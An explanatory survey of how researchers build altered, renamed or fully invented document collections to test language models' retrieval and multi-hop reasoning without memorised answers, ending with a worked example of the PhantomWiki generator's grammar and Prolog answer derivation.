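# Synthetic document collections for testing language models: how to build them and what their invented facts can show

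## Why test a language model on documents about things that do not exist

A synthetic corpus is a collection of linked documents that a program has produced about people, places and events that do not exist. It often looks like a small encyclopedia, with one article per person that lists the person's relatives, job and hobby. Some corpora use real facts with the names replaced. All the documents in a corpus describe one *world*, a full set of entities, relations and facts. The *generator* is the program that produces the world, its documents and the test questions. Researchers use these collections to measure how well a language model finds the right passage among many and combines information from several passages.

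Real documents are plentiful and more natural to read than invented ones, but a language model's training data probably included many of them, which makes a correct answer hard to interpret.

### Recalled, retrieved or deduced

When a language model correctly answers a question about a real person, the tester cannot tell from the answer how the model got it. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025), which presents a generator of fictional worlds, illustrates this with a question about Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's date of birth. A model that is given a set of encyclopedia articles and answers correctly may have retrieved the date from the article on Mozart, deduced it from other facts, such as a year of death and an age, or recalled it from training without using the articles.

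A model's *parametric knowledge* consists of the facts it can recall because training stored them in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Testers estimate this knowledge with a *closed-book* test, in which they ask the model a question without giving it any documents or a search tool.

Parametric knowledge overlaps with a narrower problem, *contamination*, which is the presence of test questions, answers or source texts in a model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites detected contamination of up to 45% on commonly used benchmarks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, in which GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option word for word 57% of the time. That would be hard to do without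 having seen the test itself. But removing every leaked question does not rule out recall, because a model can also answer a question it has never seen if it was trained on enough text about the subject.

One remedy is to change the fact. If the article now says Mozart was born in 2025 and the model still answers 1756, the answer came from memory. But Mozart appears in many other articles. Gong and colleagues point out that the article on Beethoven would also need editing, since Beethoven might have met Mozart in 1787. So would the articles on Mozart's father, his sister, and every opera of his with a premiere date. If a tester misses one of these, the corpus contradicts itself, and a model can lose the mark for sound reasoning, such as rejecting 2025 as the birth date after reading about a meeting in 1787.

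Fair marking therefore depends on internal consistency, which is hard to restore by hand in text that thousands of people wrote about one connected world. A generator instead fixes the facts first and derives the documents from them, so a date of birth can at least agree with every other article that bears on it.

### How much models answer with no documents at all

Questions that chain several facts, called *multi-hop* questions, ought to be harder to answer from memory than a question about a date of birth. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a test of about 25,000 such questions built from Wikipedia material, includes the question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The solver must find that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Each step depends on the one before, and the facts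 are usually in different documents.

Trivedi and colleagues took unusual care to ensure that a model would need the supplied text to answer the questions in MuSiQue. They composed each question from simpler ones and used trained models to filter the parts. They discarded an opening question if models came too close to the right answer without seeing any passage. For the follow-up question, they masked the name that the first step should have supplied, gave the models the passages, and discarded the question if the models could still find the answer. The check without passages covered only the opening question of each pair, but the filter still seemed to work. A model trained to answer from the question alone scored 4.6 on MuSiQue, against 19.6 on HotpotQA, an older multi-hop test.

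These are *F1* scores, the most common measure in this literature. F1 compares the words in the model's answer with those in the *answer key*, the answers that count as correct. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that appear in the key, recall (R) is the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the key is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama", then P = 2/3, R = 1, and F1 = (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Testers average this over all questions and usually multiply by 100. Exact match, a stricter measure, scores that answer 0. When a question has several correct answers, such as the names of all of David's friends, Gong and colleagues apply the same formula to whole answers instead of single words.

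Later models did much better on MuSiQue without its text. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 26.1 F1 on 1,000 of the questions with no documents. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), which introduces another generator, cites this result as a reason to doubt what a rising score on MuSiQue means. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) reports a higher score without documents, 37.6 F1, for GPT-5, which matched the answer key exactly on 25% of the questions. The small model GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 F1.

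None of this proves that MuSiQue's questions leaked into the training data. The 2021 filter showed only that the much smaller models of that time could not answer the opening questions unaided. A larger model may have learned the facts about Belfast and Northern Ireland in training. It may also skip the chain and guess the pound because Billy Giles sounds like a British name. In any of these cases, a correct answer is no longer evidence that the model found and connected the passages.

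A model's prior knowledge can also hide differences between retrieval systems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, found that GPT-5 without any documents correctly answered 50% of a sample of HotpotQA questions and 75% of a sample from QASC, a multiple-choice test on which guessing also helps. The samples were small, at 74 and 100 questions. With each of four retrieval systems attached, GPT-5 scored between 84% and 87% on HotpotQA. After the researchers replaced the names in the same questions and passages with unfamiliar ones, the scores ranged from 30% to 47%. A developer who looked only at the original test would have concluded that the choice of retrieval system hardly matters.

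Kim and colleagues responded to the problem differently and kept the weaker GPT-4o-mini for their main experiments. GPT-5 often filled in the intermediate names in a chain when its searches had not returned them, so its accuracy was a poorer measure of search quality. Their choice is workable for comparing search methods but doesn't help someone who wants to test the stronger model.

### Three ways to supply the documents

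The simplest way to give a model the documents is to put the whole corpus in the prompt, before the question. This rules out search failures, but it works only if the corpus fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) handles larger collections. A search step compares the question with every document and places only the few most similar ones in the prompt. Basic RAG searches once, before the model begins to answer, which is a weakness on multi-hop questions. Gong and colleagues give the example "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" The search can find David's article because the question contains his name, but it is likely to miss the friend's article, because the model has to read David's article to learn the friend's name. In their tests, models with one-step RAG could reliably answer only questions that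 needed a single step.

In *agentic search*, the model runs its own searches, reads the results and decides what to look for next. For example, it can open David's article, find the friend's name and search for it. This is closest to how a person would search, and one might expect it to force the model to rely on what it finds.

Evidence from web search suggests that language models rely on what they already know even when they can look things up. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require long browsing. With all tools removed, one model got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. When models had a search tool, more than half of their queries started from names or guesses that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in retrieved text. Another experiment kept the search tool but removed every document that supported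 the correct answer. Average accuracy over six models fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. Much of the searching was an attempt to confirm a guess, and when the models found no confirmation, they often abandoned guesses that were right.

The same paper tries a remedy that uses only real facts. Its 335 new questions each depend on something published in the 90 days before the test was built, and the writers left out well-known events. Closed-book accuracy fell below 2% for every model. But people had to write and check each question, and the facts will not stay new. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that constantly replacing the questions also makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, because the test has changed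 too.

### What control offers

An invented world removes recall from the comparison more directly. Gu and colleagues asked six models the same multi-hop questions twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Without the documents, the models scored about 20 F1 with the real names and close to zero with the invented ones. So if a model answers a question about invented names correctly when given the documents, the answer must have come from them, apart from an occasional lucky guess.

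The tester also has a complete record of the facts in an invented world, so a program can work out every correct answer to a question. In the real world, no one could list everyone whose hobby is birdwatching, and a model that named someone missing from the answer key might well be right. The program can also work out the intermediate steps, so the tester can check whether a wrong answer came from a document the model never found or from a mistake in combining documents it had.

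A tester who invents the documents can vary the difficulty of the questions and the size of the collection independently, which real collections seldom allow. In the fictional worlds of Gong and colleagues, the articles state only immediate family relations, so finding someone's nephew takes two steps (first a sibling, then the sibling's son) and finding a second cousin takes five. A world of fifty people fills roughly 16,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and fits easily in a prompt. A world of several thousand exceeded the context window of every model they tested. If scores fall as the questions require more steps, while the world stays at fifty people and the whole corpus is in the prompt, a failed search cannot be the cause. If scores fall as the world grows, while the questions take the same number of steps, the likely cause is trouble finding the right documents.

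Finally, the tester can discard a world after use and generate another with a different random seed, the number that starts the generator's random choices. The new world has new people with new relations, so a leaked copy of the old world is of little use for answering questions about the new one. The generator's rules stay the same, which should make scores from different worlds easier to compare than scores on successive sets of handwritten questions. It is uncertain how well changing worlds protects a test. Gong and colleagues left an empirical check of resistance to contamination to future work, and a model trained on many worlds from one generator could presumably get better at its types of question without memorising any facts.

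### The standing objection

A model may do well or badly on an invented world for reasons that do not apply to real text. Articles built from stock sentences ("The job of David is a farmer") may be easier to read than real prose, or harder to search because they all look alike. Gu and colleagues, who built such a corpus themselves, argue that success on invented material alone does not show how much a model relies on memory in ordinary use, and that failure may mean either that the reasoning was too hard or only that the model lacked background it normally has. The available results are inconclusive. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 exactly the documents it needed for their HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy was 84% with the original names but 43% with the replacements, even though they had checked that the structure of the reasoning stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic,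 went from 93% to 73%. Some of that loss may have occurred because the models could no longer use what they remembered about the real names, and some because the replacement damaged the text, but the accuracy figures do not show how much each contributed. Gu and colleagues saw no comparable loss. Their models received the needed documents along with distractors, which are documents that resemble the needed ones but do not answer the question, and did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better. They suggest that stored facts about the real names had interfered with the models' reading.

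## Altering real text, renaming it or inventing it: the choice and the benchmarks that made it

To stop a model from answering from memory, benchmark builders have to decide how much real material to keep. Changing one name or number in a real text takes little work and leaves most of the prose as people wrote it. Replacing every name hides who the text is about but keeps the relations between the people and things in it. Inventing the people, places and events means the model can't have memorized the answers, though the result may look little like a real document. Researchers have built benchmarks in all three ways since 2015. Several are too easy for current models, and researchers still dispute what the scores on others measured.

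### Changing the answer in a real passage

A *perturbed benchmark* is a test made by altering names, numbers or facts in existing material. The simplest kind, *entity substitution*, changes a single answer. The review *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes it as the most popular way to test a question-answering system on text that conflicts with its parametric knowledge.

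Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues wrote a program that alters real text automatically, described in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). It takes a question whose answer is a name, date or number, finds the answer in the accompanying passage, and replaces every occurrence with something else. For example, one passage states that the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. The program changes Germany to Taiwan in both the passage and the answer key. A model given the altered passage and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War still answers Germany.

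They tested T5, an early language model from Google, after training it further on sets of questions and passages. They counted only the questions it had answered correctly with the original passage, and sorted its answers with the altered passage into the original answer, the substitute and anything else. They then computed a memorization ratio, M = p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions in 100, the substitute to 50 and some other answer to 30, M = 20/70, or about 29%.

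A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substitute answer to more than half of the questions. It gave the original answer to up to 20% of questions, and a model trained on news articles did so for up to 75%. On questions from the training set, or with answers that also occurred there, the proportion of original answers rose with model size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

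The Taiwan example also shows a problem with using altered text to test reasoning. A model that answers Germany may have ignored the passage, or it may have read the passage and concluded that it contains a mistake. The second response would be sensible, since Taiwan was a Japanese colony in 1917 and Japan was on the same side as the United States, but both count as the same error. The model saw only one passage in this experiment. In a searchable collection, unaltered articles would also contradict the "correct" answer, as with Mozart's changed date of birth. Such a test measures both how a model settles conflicts between sources and whether it can find and combine facts, and a single score cannot separate the two.

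Substitution can also make passages less grammatical and their answers harder to find. Human graders judged 84% of the ordinary substitutions grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages, and they found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Some of the models' answers matched neither the original answer nor the substituted one. For example, one model answered "the oiled bird" when the passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile".

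Longpre and colleagues tested the swap without a conflict by replacing some answers with another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, and accepting either name. On questions it had previously got right, the model still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Strict marking explains part of this, because in 40% of the cases the researchers inspected, the model had given another correct form of the name. The remaining cases suggest that even an edit that keeps the meaning can lower a model's score.

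The habit of falling back on memory was also easy to reduce through training. After the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. A score on such a test may therefore depend heavily on whether the developer trained for it.

### Writing a new passage around a false fact

A language model can write a fresh paragraph instead of patching an old one, which avoids the broken grammar. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) built the Fakepedia dataset this way in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*. They started from facts that a small model, GPT2-XL, reliably recalled, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and replaced the last element of each to make 21,308 false ones. A language model then wrote a paragraph supporting each false fact, for example by placing the tower in Rome. In a harder version, the paragraph only implies the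 false fact, through a second false fact that the reader has to combine with the first.

Each tested model chose between the true answer and the one in the paragraph. GPT-4 Turbo chose the paragraph's answer 28% of the time when instructed to rely only on the text, and 1% of the time without that instruction. Mistral 7B, a much smaller and generally weaker model, chose it 92% of the time with the instruction and 90% without it.

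A model that guessed would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored far below that, so it must have identified the true answer and chosen it. The results make no sense as a ranking of reading ability, since they put a small open model far above one of the strongest models of 2023. On the harder version, where the falsehood was less obvious, GPT-4 Turbo rose to 50% with the instruction. Monea and colleagues point out that it may have been guessing, but they also suggest that it rejects the text less often when the text calls for reasoning.

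These limits don't make Fakepedia less suited to its own purpose, which was to study how models choose between memory and text. The scores describe models that developers have long since replaced. Whether newer models accept false documents more readily is a separate question from whether they can reason about them, and a tester who cares only about reasoning would do better to avoid text that conflicts with a model's memory.

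### Rewriting the passage and its questions together

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered much more of each text. They had a language model replace names, noun phrases and other key words throughout 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the results into Chinese and back to change the wording. People checked the grammar and searched the internet to make sure that the new facts were not already there. A language model then wrote three multi-hop questions for each passage, one each of two, three and four steps, with sub-questions for every step.

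GPT-4 scored 82.3 F1 on a sample of HotpotQA questions and 62.8 on the two-step questions about rewritten passages. The paper treats the gap as a sign that memory inflates scores on Wikipedia-based tests. But the two sets contain different questions, and nobody had matched them for difficulty. On a sample from MuSiQue, which also comes from Wikipedia, GPT-4 scored 65.4. Memory therefore seems to add about 20 points when the rewritten passages are compared with HotpotQA, but fewer than three when they are compared with MuSiQue.

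A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a fair comparison. Wu and colleagues rewrote another 300 passages, this time from HotpotQA itself, and used only two-step questions. GPT-4 scored 78.6 F1 on the originals, 70.5 after key words were replaced, and 67.3 after the passages were then translated into Chinese and back. The translation was not meant to change any facts, yet it accounts for more than a quarter of the total loss. The model may have benefited from familiar sentences in the original, or the translation may have made the passages harder to follow, but the experiment cannot show which.

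The sub-questions were the more useful addition. In one analysis, GPT-3.5 gave the right final answer to 31% of the two-step questions, but for more than half of those correct answers it got at least one sub-question wrong. GPT-4 did so for about 18% of its correct answers. The marking required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently. Even so, a correct final answer about altered text is weaker evidence of correct reasoning than it seems.

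The replacement was also incomplete. In the paper's example, the invented Alice Brown coaches the real Chinese national basketball team, so the passage may still contradict what a model knows about that team. A developer can also train on a public file of altered passages, although the paper presents its fixed set as one that will stay uncontaminated.

### Changing the numbers

Arithmetic problems avoid the conflict with memory, since a model has no stored facts about how many kiwis an invented boy picked. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to produce 5,000 questions. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the variants.

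Most of the 25 models scored lower when the names and numbers in the problems were changed. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The paper concluded that language models probably imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. This claim reached a very large audience.

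Later work undermined much of the evidence for it. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov noticed that the template printed as an illustration cannot produce the question it came from, because the question involves 62 toys and the template draws a number between 100 and 500. Models make more mistakes when they add larger numbers. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the model's overall drop, although it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one point.

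Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found the same problem in the full dataset, where the numbers are systematically larger than in the originals. They also reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that treats the 50 variants of a question as related, because a model that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Four of those changes were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers, and five were no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompt formats they tried.

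A lack of significance does not prove that the models had memorised nothing. With only 100 original questions, a score of 88% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 80% and 93%, so the test could not have detected a modest effect in one model. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they do not think extensive statistical testing adds much to the paper.

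The largest drops in accuracy came on GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds a remark that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks some kiwis, and five of them "were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 points. GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and o1-preview, the strongest model in the test, scored 77.4%.

Apple, where the research took place, did not release these questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports an attempt to recreate them in 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. One language model wrote 945 remarks meant to be irrelevant, and the models' scores fell about as much as in the original paper. A second language model judged only 117 of the remarks truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a note that three of a player's baskets had counted for two points instead of three, which a careful reader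 would surely include in the total. On the questions with the 117 accepted remarks, scores fell by zero to two points, too little to distinguish from no drop.

The filter used a language model to identify ambiguous remarks, so it may have removed some that mislead language models but not people. When a second reviewing model kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

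GSM-Symbolic is of little use for testing current models, since GPT-4o and o1-mini already scored about 95% on its main set in 2024. Its history still shows that altering a test to stop models from answering from memory can also make the questions harder, and that either effect would lower the score in the same way.

### Keeping the logic and disguising the rest

Another way to stop a model from relying on memory is to keep every fact but make it unrecognisable. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with problems from the Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. A model may have learned something about the language in training and could then answer without working out the rules. To prevent this, experts wrote instructions for changing the spelling of each problem while keeping the steps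 needed to solve it.

Suppose a puzzle gives the Swahili words *mtoto* ("child"), *watoto* ("children"), *mtu* ("person") and *watu* ("people"). A solver can infer that *m-* becomes *wa-* in the plural. If we consistently replace each letter with another, the words might become *klulu*, *pilulu*, *klo* and *pilo*. The solver can still infer that *k-* becomes *pi-*, but knowing Swahili no longer helps.

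The benchmark has 1,203 questions with 6,995 parts. Khouja and colleagues conclude that knowledge and memorisation often contribute to models' scores on such problems. The disguise introduces no false statements, so a model doesn't have to choose between the text and the truth. It could still make the problems harder, since strange spellings break up into unusual tokens. The method also suits puzzles better than documents. Each problem contains all the examples needed to solve it, so solving it doesn't require searching a collection.

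Renaming applies the same principle to a collection of documents. When Gu and colleagues changed Toronto to Metrovale, they also changed the University of Toronto to the University of Metrovale, and other derived names to match. If a tester does this throughout, no familiar person or place remains, so the corpus contradicts nothing the model learned in training. However, the relations between the entities are still real, and a model might conceivably recognise a famous person from an unusual combination of them.

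### Short invented stories

Fully invented worlds are older than most of these altered tests. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, 20 sets of tiny stories that a program generates. Each set tests one skill, an idea borrowed from software testing, in which programmers check one function at a time. One task needs a single fact from the story, others need two or three, and others involve counting, lists or yes-or-no answers. In a typical example, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the model has to say where the football is. Most answers are a single word.

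As in other generated worlds, the answers are certain and a model can't answer from memory, but the stories are very short. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) analyses 12 of the tasks and reports that the average story has 6 sentences in the simplest task and about 52 in the longest, and that each question depends on at most three sentences. Any current model can process a whole story at once, so no search is needed.

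By the end of 2016, Henaff and colleagues had built a small neural network, with a separate memory slot for each entity, that passed all 20 tasks after training on 10,000 examples of each. The training and test stories came from the same program and used the same few names and verbs, so a system could learn the program's patterns without learning to read in general. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) likewise notes that the limited vocabulary and set of entities may limit how far results generalise.

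CLUTRR, which Sinha and colleagues released in 2019, made the language more varied and the chains longer. A program draws up a family tree and selects a chain of relations, and crowd workers describe the relations in their own words. The model has to infer a relation that the story leaves out, for example that a man's sister's daughter is his niece. The researchers trained models on short chains and tested them on chains of up to ten relations. Accuracy fell as the chains grew. A network given the family relations as a graph did better than the models that had to read the story, which suggests that part of the difficulty was in the language rather than the logic.

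RuleTaker, by Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), replaced stories with facts and rules in plain English. One example states that Gary is cold and that all cold people are quiet, and the model must decide whether Gary is quiet. A program works out each answer by formal logic. The researchers' trained model reached 99% accuracy, and over 95% on questions that needed longer chains of reasoning than any in its training data. ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues (2021), followed with a model that also writes out the proof. One version of its data allows "unknown" as an answer, so a model cannot treat everything unproved as false.

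A benchmark can measure little further progress if the paper introducing it already reports a score of 99%. New stories from the same generator are no harder for a model that has learned the pattern. These collections are now mainly useful for studying how models learn, or as a quick check on a particular kind of inference. They are too small to test retrieval. Some later testers have made them larger by hiding the facts in long stretches of unrelated text, as needle-in-a-haystack tests do. PhantomWiki, the generator of fictional worlds by Gong and colleagues, enlarges the world itself, so that the surrounding articles resemble the one the model needs.

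### Fiction written by people

The other way to get longer and more natural documents is to pay writers. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) commissioned 17,954 articles of about 1,000 words on invented events, in 17 categories such as local news and cybersecurity. One article is about a cyberattack on the fictional Greenfield University. Each article comes with five questions, 89,770 in all.

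The workers who wrote the questions saw only a summary of the article. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full text and marked about a fifth of the questions as unanswerable because they found none. Testers can use these questions to check whether a model responds that the text does not contain the answer.

All 18 models tested had higher recall on TriviaQA, an older set of questions about real facts, than on RepLiQA, which uses invented articles. Recall for Cohere's Command R+ was half as high on RepLiQA. Some smaller models beat larger ones from the same family on the invented articles, as when GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4o. The paper suggests that models rely more on memory than on the text they are given, but the two sets differ in more than whether their facts are real, so the gap does not measure memory alone.

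A second experiment is more convincing because it compares scores on each dataset with and without the documents. Without them, scores on TriviaQA barely changed, while scores on RepLiQA became very poor because the models could not guess what people had invented for it.

Writing the collection was slow and fairly expensive. Each article took between an hour and an hour and a half to write and annotate, not counting research, so the whole collection took roughly 18,000 to 27,000 hours. The workers, all in India, earned a combined 620 rupees per article, or about 11 million rupees in total (some $130,000 at 2024 exchange rates), before any fee for the company that hired them. Monteiro and colleagues told the writers not to use language models and ran the articles through detection software, but acknowledge that some machine-written text may remain.

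To slow contamination, the researchers divided the collection into five parts and scheduled their release between June 2024 and June 2025. They advised testers to use the newest part. That protection ended with the last release, and replacing the collection would require repeating all the work.

The questions have also become easy, at least for retrieval. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 retrieval systems, including agents that ran their own searches, on RepLiQA's articles. On 91% of the human-written questions, all 12 systems found every document they needed in every run. On new questions that a language model wrote about the same articles, the figure was 12%. So the articles can still support a hard test if someone writes harder questions. Those questions would still be limited, because the writers produced each article separately. Greenfield University, for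 example, has no history, staff or rivals in the other 17,953 articles. The articles do not form a world in the sense used here, and the original questions never require a model to connect two of them.

### How the routes compare

To test whether a model will follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training, a tester has to alter a real fact. To measure retrieval and reasoning without that conflict, it is better to rename everything or invent everything. Renaming keeps the uneven structure of real knowledge and allows a direct comparison with the original text, while inventing gives the tester full control over the size of the invented world and the difficulty of the questions.

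| Route | Leakage | Consistency | Realism | Cost | Renewability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing facts in real passages | The model may still remember the original fact | Conflicts with memory and with unaltered documents | High, apart from some damaged sentences | Low; more if people check the results | Easy to make new changes |
| Changing numbers in word problems | Low for answers, but the problem stays familiar | No conflict, but difficulty can shift | Same as the original problems | Some handwork for each template, then almost nothing | New numbers on demand, same problems |
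| Disguising the spelling and keeping the logic | Low | Good if experts write the rules | Low; the words look strange | Expert work on each problem | New disguises, same problems |
| Renaming everything in a real body of facts | Low, though the relations remain real | Good if derived names change too | Fairly high | Low once the program exists | New names and new selections of facts |
| Generating short invented stories | No real facts to recall, but models can learn the patterns | Guaranteed by the program | Very low | Very low | Unlimited, but no harder |
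| Paying people to write fiction | None before publication | Only within each document | High | Over an hour of work per document | Only by paying again |
| Generating a large invented world | No real facts to recall, but models may learn the patterns | Good if all documents come from one set of facts | Low with stock sentences | Low once the program exists | A new world for each random seed |

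## Generating the facts, and questions whose answers can be proved

PhantomWiki, the generator by Gong and colleagues, invents every fact in its worlds. SynthWorlds, by Gu and colleagues, copies real facts from a public database and renames the people and things in them. In both, the correct answers follow from the world's list of facts, so nobody has to judge them. But PhantomWiki finds every correct answer to a question, while SynthWorlds only establishes that the answer in its key is correct, and there may be others.

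### Inventing a population

PhantomWiki starts with family trees. The program picks a person, adds a parent or a child, and repeats this until the world has the number of people the tester requested. Limits on the number of generations and on children per person keep the trees plausible. *On-Demand Datasets for Reasoning and Retrieval Evaluation*, the generator's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), gives the settings for a world of 5,000 people in 100 separate trees of up to 50 people each.

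Friendships connect the trees. The program gives every pair of people the same chance of being friends, which produces an Erdős–Rényi random graph. The tester normally sets this chance by choosing the average number of friends per person.

The program then gives each person a first name that matches their gender, a surname from the family tree, and a date of birth consistent with those of their relatives. It also picks one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies at random, regardless of anything else about the person, so a farmer's son is no more likely than anyone else to be a farmer.

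Gong and colleagues calculate that the number of possible worlds grows as about 2^(n²) · cⁿ, where n is the number of people and c is the number of ways to fill in one person's job, hobby and other personal facts. The first factor overestimates the number of possible friendship networks, because friendship in PhantomWiki is mutual and n people form only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, which gives 2^1225, or about 10^369, possible networks. In most of these, a typical person is friends with about half of the others, and the program will almost never generate a network like that. If people have three friends on average, the program could still plausibly generate more than 10^120 different networks.

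A tester will therefore never get the same world twice by accident. The count is a poor measure of how different the worlds are, since they all contain the same kinds of relations and questions.

Generating a world takes about 1 second for 100 people, 21 seconds for 10,000, under 6 minutes for 100,000 and 3.9 hours for a million. For a million people, the facts and articles take about 21 minutes and the questions take the rest. Gong and colleagues ran the program on ordinary processors and used no language model.

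Testers should report both a world's settings and the version of the program that generated it, so that anyone can rebuild it. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*, for example, reports a 2026 test on a PhantomWiki world of 500 people generated with seed 1. PyPI lists releases of PhantomWiki from version 0.5.0 in February 2025 to 1.0.3 in February 2026, and a change in the code could produce a different world from the same seed. Seed 1 also appears in the package's instructions, so a tester who wants an unpublished world should pick another.

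### Questions from a grammar, answers from a logic program

PhantomWiki writes its questions with a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with words or with further placeholders. In slightly simplified form, the rules are:

```
QUESTION -> Who is PERSON?
QUESTION -> What is the ATTRIBUTE of PERSON?
QUESTION -> How many RELATIONS does PERSON have?
PERSON   -> the RELATION of PERSON
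PERSON   -> the person whose ATTRIBUTE is VALUE
PERSON   -> NAME
```

The program can apply the fourth rule repeatedly, turning "Who is PERSON?" into "Who is the nephew of PERSON?", then "Who is the nephew of the friend of PERSON?", and so on, until it chooses a name or an attribute to end the chain. The tester sets a limit on this repetition, called the recursion depth. At a depth of 20, the grammar yields 50 templates, of which 17 begin with "Who is", 16 with "What is" and 17 with "How many". The longest "Who is" templates chain eight relations. Gong and colleagues filled in each template ten times to get 500 questions per world.

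A PERSON phrase contains at most one other PERSON phrase, so every question is a single chain. The grammar can't generate a question about someone who is both Anna's friend and Edith's nephew, although Gong and colleagues say that adding such questions would be easy.

To find the answers, the program stores the world in Prolog, a logic programming language that dates from the 1970s. A Prolog fact is a relation followed by the things it connects, such as `hobby("David", "birdwatching")`. A rule defines one relation in terms of others:

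```
nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y).
```

This means that Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. The commas mean "and". A query has the same form as a fact but leaves some of the names open. *π-CoT* (2025), which applies Prolog to multi-hop questions about real facts, explains that a solution is a set of values for those names that satisfies the whole query.

The generator builds each question and its query together. Whenever it adds "the friend of" to the question, it adds `friend(X1, X2)` to the query. No one has to translate the English question into a query afterwards, so the answer key cannot contain errors caused by misreading the question.

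Prolog searches for every solution, and it treats anything it cannot derive as false. This is safe because the fact list is complete.

### A world of six people

The following world is small enough to work through by hand. It leaves out spouses to keep the list short.

| Person | Born | Job | Hobby | Immediate family | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Reed | 931 | farmer | birdwatching | none | Bram |
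| Edith Hale | 902 | actuary | birdwatching | son Bram, daughter Cora | Dov |
| Bram Hale | 930 | baker | chess | mother Edith, sister Cora | Anna |
| Cora Hale | 933 | surveyor | pottery | mother Edith, brother Bram, sons Dov and Finn | none |
| Dov Hale | 958 | nurse | rowing | mother Cora, brother Finn | Edith |
| Finn Hale | 961 | pilot | chess | mother Cora, brother Dov | none |

The question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" Gong and colleagues use the same question as an example and give this query for it:

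```
?- nephew(X2, Y), friend(X1, X2), hobby(X1, "birdwatching").
```

The order of the conditions does not affect the answer, and it is easiest to start from the right:

1. `hobby(X1, "birdwatching")` holds for Anna and for Edith, so X1 can be either of them.
2. `friend(X1, X2)` gives Bram as Anna's friend and Dov as Edith's.
3. `nephew(X2, Y)` calls the rule. Bram has one sibling, Cora, and her sons are Dov and Finn, so both are Bram's nephews. Dov also has one sibling, Finn, but Finn has no son, so Dov has no nephew.

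The answer set is {Dov Hale, Finn Hale}. Each answer has a short proof. Finn is correct because Anna watches birds, Bram is Anna's friend, Cora is Bram's sister and Finn is Cora's son.

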